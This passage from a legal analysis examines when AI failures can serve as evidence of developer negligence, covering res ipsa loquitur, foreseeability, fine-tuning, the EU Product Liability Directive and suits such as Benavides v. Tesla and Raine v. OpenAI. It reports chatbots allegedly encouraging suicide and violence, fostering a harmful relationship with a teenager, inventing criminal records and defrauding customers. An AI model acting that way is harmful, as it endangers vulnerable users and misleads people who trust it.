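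Ramakrishnan therefore proposes a "behavioral malfunction" rule, under which a plaintiff who shows that a model malfunctioned could reach the jury without other evidence of breach. The jury could still find for the developer. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it took care, which some courts would probably resist. Law360's *Fla. Panel Nixes Negligence Inference In Motorcycle Crash* describes a case in which a motorcycle tipped over and injured the passenger. The appeals court ordered a new trial because the judge had wrongly told jurors they could infer negligence unless the driver proved otherwise.

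He suggests two definitions of a malfunction: behavior that would be seriously unlawful and harmful if a person did it, or behavior that violates a clear safety expectation. Both depend on how bad the failure is, not on whether it happens more often to careless developers than to careful ones. A chatbot that invents a criminal record for a real person may meet either definition, but carefully developed chatbots also invent facts. A popular chatbot has so many conversations that even a careful developer should expect a few terrible ones.

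The severity of a failure still has some value as evidence. Hand's test requires more precautions against graver harms, so careful developers should have fewer grave failures. Developers have also known for years that models can encourage suicide, and they can test for it cheaply. If a model encouraged suicide in only 0.6 percent of conversations with suicidal users, 500 realistic tests would have a 95 percent chance of revealing it at least once.

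Courts could improve the rule by asking whether the malfunction is reproducible, because modest testing should catch a failure that keeps recurring. An expert could give the same model the conversation up to the harmful reply and have it respond 100 separate times. This would cost very little compared with a trial, but the developer would have to preserve the old model and its settings.

A plaintiff can also lose against a careless developer. Ramakrishnan points out that American negligence law seldom covers purely financial or emotional harm. If a negligently developed AI sales agent defrauds a customer, the customer may have no negligence claim, because the developer owed no legal duty to prevent that kind of loss. A dismissal for this reason is not evidence that the developer took care.

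Liability can also discourage companies from investigating their own models, since what they find may help a future plaintiff. Ramakrishnan considers this especially dangerous for AI, because developers know far more about the risks than anyone else. He concludes that lawsuits cannot replace regulation that makes companies investigate.

### What the developer could have foreseen

Developers can also argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm. American courts consider foreseeability when deciding whether the defendant owed the injured person a duty of care, whether it breached that duty, and whether the harm was closely enough connected to the breach (proximate cause).

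*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, a *Journal of Tort Law* article republished by the Institute for Law and AI, argues that a developer should not escape liability just because the exact path to the harm was new or obscure. It says AI systems are opaque and unpredictable partly because developers choose accuracy and efficiency over models that people can understand. It therefore recommends that courts decide duty using broad rules that favor plaintiffs, and examine the details of each case only when deciding breach and proximate cause. It recommends no change where the law on foreseeability already favors plaintiffs.

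This reform would stop judges from dismissing some cases before anyone looks at the developer's records, but it would not make negligence more probable. The article's premise also needs a limit, because choosing an opaque design is careless only if a reasonable developer would have chosen differently. If no company can build an equally useful model that is easier to predict, the burden of the precaution under Hand's test includes everything users would lose. A developer that passed over a more predictable version with nearly the same performance would be easier to blame.

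A lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University shows how much a developer's liability depends on what it must foresee. A woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

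A company with hundreds of millions of users can foresee that some of them will discuss plans for violence, even though OpenAI could not have foreseen the gunman's particular plan before he used ChatGPT. That general risk should determine how much testing and monitoring a careful developer does. What the gunman wrote matters for whether reasonable monitoring would have caught him.

### Users, deployers and fine-tuners

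Boadle controlled his warehouse, but many people may influence an AI system before it causes harm. Casey, like New York's judges, would not take the exclusive control requirement literally. Ramakrishnan thinks control is little help in identifying the failures that suggest a negligent developer, and he prefers the wording of section 17, which does not mention control.

Control still helps determine who was negligent. A careful developer might not have been able to stop a user who spends hours finding a way around a chatbot's safeguards. But if a simple excuse defeats the same safeguards, the developer bears most of the blame, because anyone testing them should have tried that.

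A deployer decides where to use the system and can usually switch it off. Suppose a developer warns that it has not tested its diagnostic program on children, and a hospital uses the program on children anyway. A wrong diagnosis is then evidence against the hospital. Under a California law that took effect in January 2026, neither the developer nor the hospital could defend itself by claiming that the AI had acted autonomously. The court would still have to decide which of them was careless.

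Experiments can often show whether a failure came from the developer's original model or from later fine-tuning by someone else. Suppose a bank fine-tunes a model, which then begins to insult customers. An expert runs 10,000 test conversations with each version and finds 2 insults from the original and 300 from the bank's version. Fine-tuning therefore accounts for about 99 percent of the insults from the bank's version. The developer may still share the blame if it sold the fine-tuning service without warning customers about a danger it knew of.

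The original manufacturer can still be liable for a modified product, depending on whether the modification explains the failure. *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On* (Rabb, 2026) reports that a Florida appeals court upheld a $103 million award against Ford after a modified Mustang exploded in 2017.

### Presuming a defect instead of negligence

The presumption in Rabb's title concerns a defect rather than negligence. Many American states have a similar rule called the malfunction doctrine. Section 3 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability lets a court infer a defect from an incident "of a kind that ordinarily occurs as a result of product defect". The court cannot draw this inference if the incident resulted solely from other causes, including defects that arose after the sale. If a new car's brakes fail on the way home from the dealer, the buyer does not have to identify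 the broken part.

The brakes may have failed because one car left the factory with a cracked part. Even careful factories occasionally make such a car, and the manufacturer has to pay for the harm whether or not it was negligent. A court can therefore infer a defect from the failure and award compensation without deciding whether anyone was careless.

Software is different because every copy of a version has the same code. A flaw in one copy is normally in all of them, so lawyers would usually treat it as a design defect. Most states judge a design by whether a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Casey notes that this comparison closely resembles Hand's test, and he argues that courts have abandoned most of the idea of "strict" products liability, though scholars still use the name. Inferring that an AI system is defective may therefore come close to inferring that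 its developer was negligent.

The doctrine also requires a failure that ordinarily indicates a defect. A gun detector that raised an alarm at every empty corridor would clearly meet this requirement. A single false alarm, like the one at Kenwood, probably would not, because even good detectors raise some. Ramakrishnan reports that no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. If AI software is a service, plaintiffs have to rely mainly on negligence.

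### The presumptions in European law

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. An injured person must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but Article 10 contains five presumptions that can help.

Suppose a new app tells a diabetic user to take ten times the correct dose of insulin, and he collapses.

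1. **The developer withholds evidence.** If the user presents a plausible claim, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results. If it does not comply, the court presumes that the app is defective. Defying a court is also better evidence of carelessness than ignoring a journalist, because a careful developer has less reason to do it.

2. **The app breaks a safety rule.** The court presumes a defect if the user shows that the app violated a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm. This presumption is the closest to negligence, because the law had told the developer in advance what to do.

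3. **The malfunction is obvious.** The court presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the harm during reasonably foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances. A tenfold overdose probably qualifies, but a dose slightly above what most doctors would choose probably does not.

4. **The harm fits the defect.** Once the user has established that the app is defective, the court presumes that the defect caused any harm of a kind typically consistent with it. A collapse from low blood sugar is typical of an insulin overdose. A skin infection is not.

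5. **Proof is too difficult.** Even after disclosure, technical complexity may make it excessively difficult for the user to prove the defect or the causal link. The court must then presume whichever he cannot prove, provided he shows that it is likely.

The last presumption's effect will depend on how courts interpret "likely" and how much proof a country normally requires. If "likely" means more probable than not, the presumption adds little in countries such as Ireland, where that is already the ordinary standard. But it could matter a great deal in Germany, where a judge normally has to be fully convinced.

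The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. It can also generally escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, which is harder than proving reasonable care. If a researcher had already published a way to find the defect, the defense would probably fail, even if the method was too expensive for Hand's test to require. A careful developer can therefore lose under the directive, so a judgment against a developer is only limited evidence of negligence.

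The directive also deals with fine-tuning. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, counts as its manufacturer.

A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive of September 2022, would have helped people who sued for negligence. If a developer ignored an order to disclose evidence, the court would have presumed that the developer had breached its duty of care. In some cases where the claimant had proved negligence, the court would also have presumed that the negligence caused the AI's output. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it expected no agreement. Each country's law therefore still determines when an AI failure is evidence of negligence.

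### What plaintiffs infer and what they allege

American plaintiffs usually combine inferences from the harm with direct allegations about how the developer built, tested or released the system. The table separates the two for the best-known suits. Only the first suit listed has produced a verdict.

| Lawsuit | Inference from the harm | Direct allegation about the developer | Latest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
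| *Benavides v. Tesla* | A car that drove into a parked vehicle had an unsafe design | Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on unsuitable roads and did too little to keep them attentive | Verdict against Tesla in August 2025, under appeal in July 2026 |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | A chatbot that drew a 14-year-old into a harmful relationship was unsafe for children | The founders released technology that Google had considered too risky | Settlement reported in January 2026 |
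| *Raine v. OpenAI* | A chatbot that encouraged a suicidal teenager had inadequate safeguards | OpenAI cut months of safety testing to one week | Complaint filed in August 2025, no verdict |
| Eight state suits against OpenAI | Harm to users shows that ChatGPT was not as safe as OpenAI claimed | OpenAI ignored internal warnings and tested too little | Filed in October 2026 |

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Florida with Autopilot on when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car passed a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. A federal jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible. It ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to a 2026 report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决*.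 In July 2026, three state attorneys general asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or reduce the punitive damages.

The crash alone was weak evidence against Tesla, since a driver who stops watching the road can crash any car. The evidence that Tesla had notice was stronger. After investigating Joshua Brown's death, the NTSB said in 2017 that Autopilot lacked safeguards against misuse by drivers. Casey had argued that Brown ruled out a failure-to-warn claim against Tesla by ignoring the car's warnings. But Benavides and Angulo were bystanders and had received no warnings.

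The jury found that the car was defective and that Tesla had failed to warn of the danger. Those findings do not by themselves establish negligence, but Florida allows punitive damages only for gross negligence or intentional misconduct. The $200 million punitive award therefore implies that the jury thought Tesla had been at least grossly negligent. The case also shows a limit of Casey's reliance on logs, because Tesla said it could not find crash data that an expert for the plaintiffs later recovered from the car.

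The *Garcia* case settled without any finding on whether the defendants took reasonable care. Sewell Setzer III died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of his mother's claims proceed and treated the app as a product for the claims about its design. Ramakrishnan cites this order as some evidence that such plaintiffs will be able to prove negligence. The evidence is weak, because a judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true. The settlement adds little, since careful companies also settle to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial.

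Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. In the complaint Ramakrishnan describes, Raine's family allege that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, moved the launch of GPT-4o to May 13, 2024, one day ahead of Google's new Gemini model. They say he overruled safety staff who wanted more time for red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. OpenAI denies responsibility. It said in its court response that Raine had misused ChatGPT and that the chatbot had told him more than 100 times to seek help.

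If the family proves that OpenAI rushed its tests, it will not need to infer this from the chatbot's replies, but it will still have to show that better testing would have prevented the harm. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A few dozen long test conversations might have revealed that problem, which months of short ones could have missed.

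The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's automated system flagged 377 of Raine's messages for self-harm while he was using ChatGPT. If true, this may be a stronger ground for a claim than the rushed launch, because it concerns what the company could have done after its own system detected the danger. OpenAI's admission that it had not tested for flattery is less useful because it concerned an update released about two weeks after Raine died.

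In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents people suing technology companies, announced three new negligence suits against OpenAI, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that many of the group's earlier California cases are now proceeding together.

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. The states coordinated their complaints and used the same outside lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages, so the complaints are not independent evidence. If one allegation about OpenAI's testing is wrong, it may be wrong in all eight.

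These suits are also mainly about deception. The states say that OpenAI told parents and other users that its products were safe when they were not. They cite cases in which ChatGPT allegedly assisted violence, failed to discourage suicide, gave dangerous medical advice or encouraged delusions. Such failures can show that a safety claim was false even if the developer took reasonable care, because a carefully developed product can still be less safe than advertised. A state could therefore win on its main claim without proving negligence.

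The allegations about testing are closer to negligence. The states allege that whistleblowers and others inside OpenAI had pointed out the dangers, and that the company hurried from one release to the next without enough safety testing. Iowa brings a separate claim about how OpenAI tested autonomous agents. To support these allegations, the states will need OpenAI's test plans, results and internal messages, which they can demand as the cases proceed.
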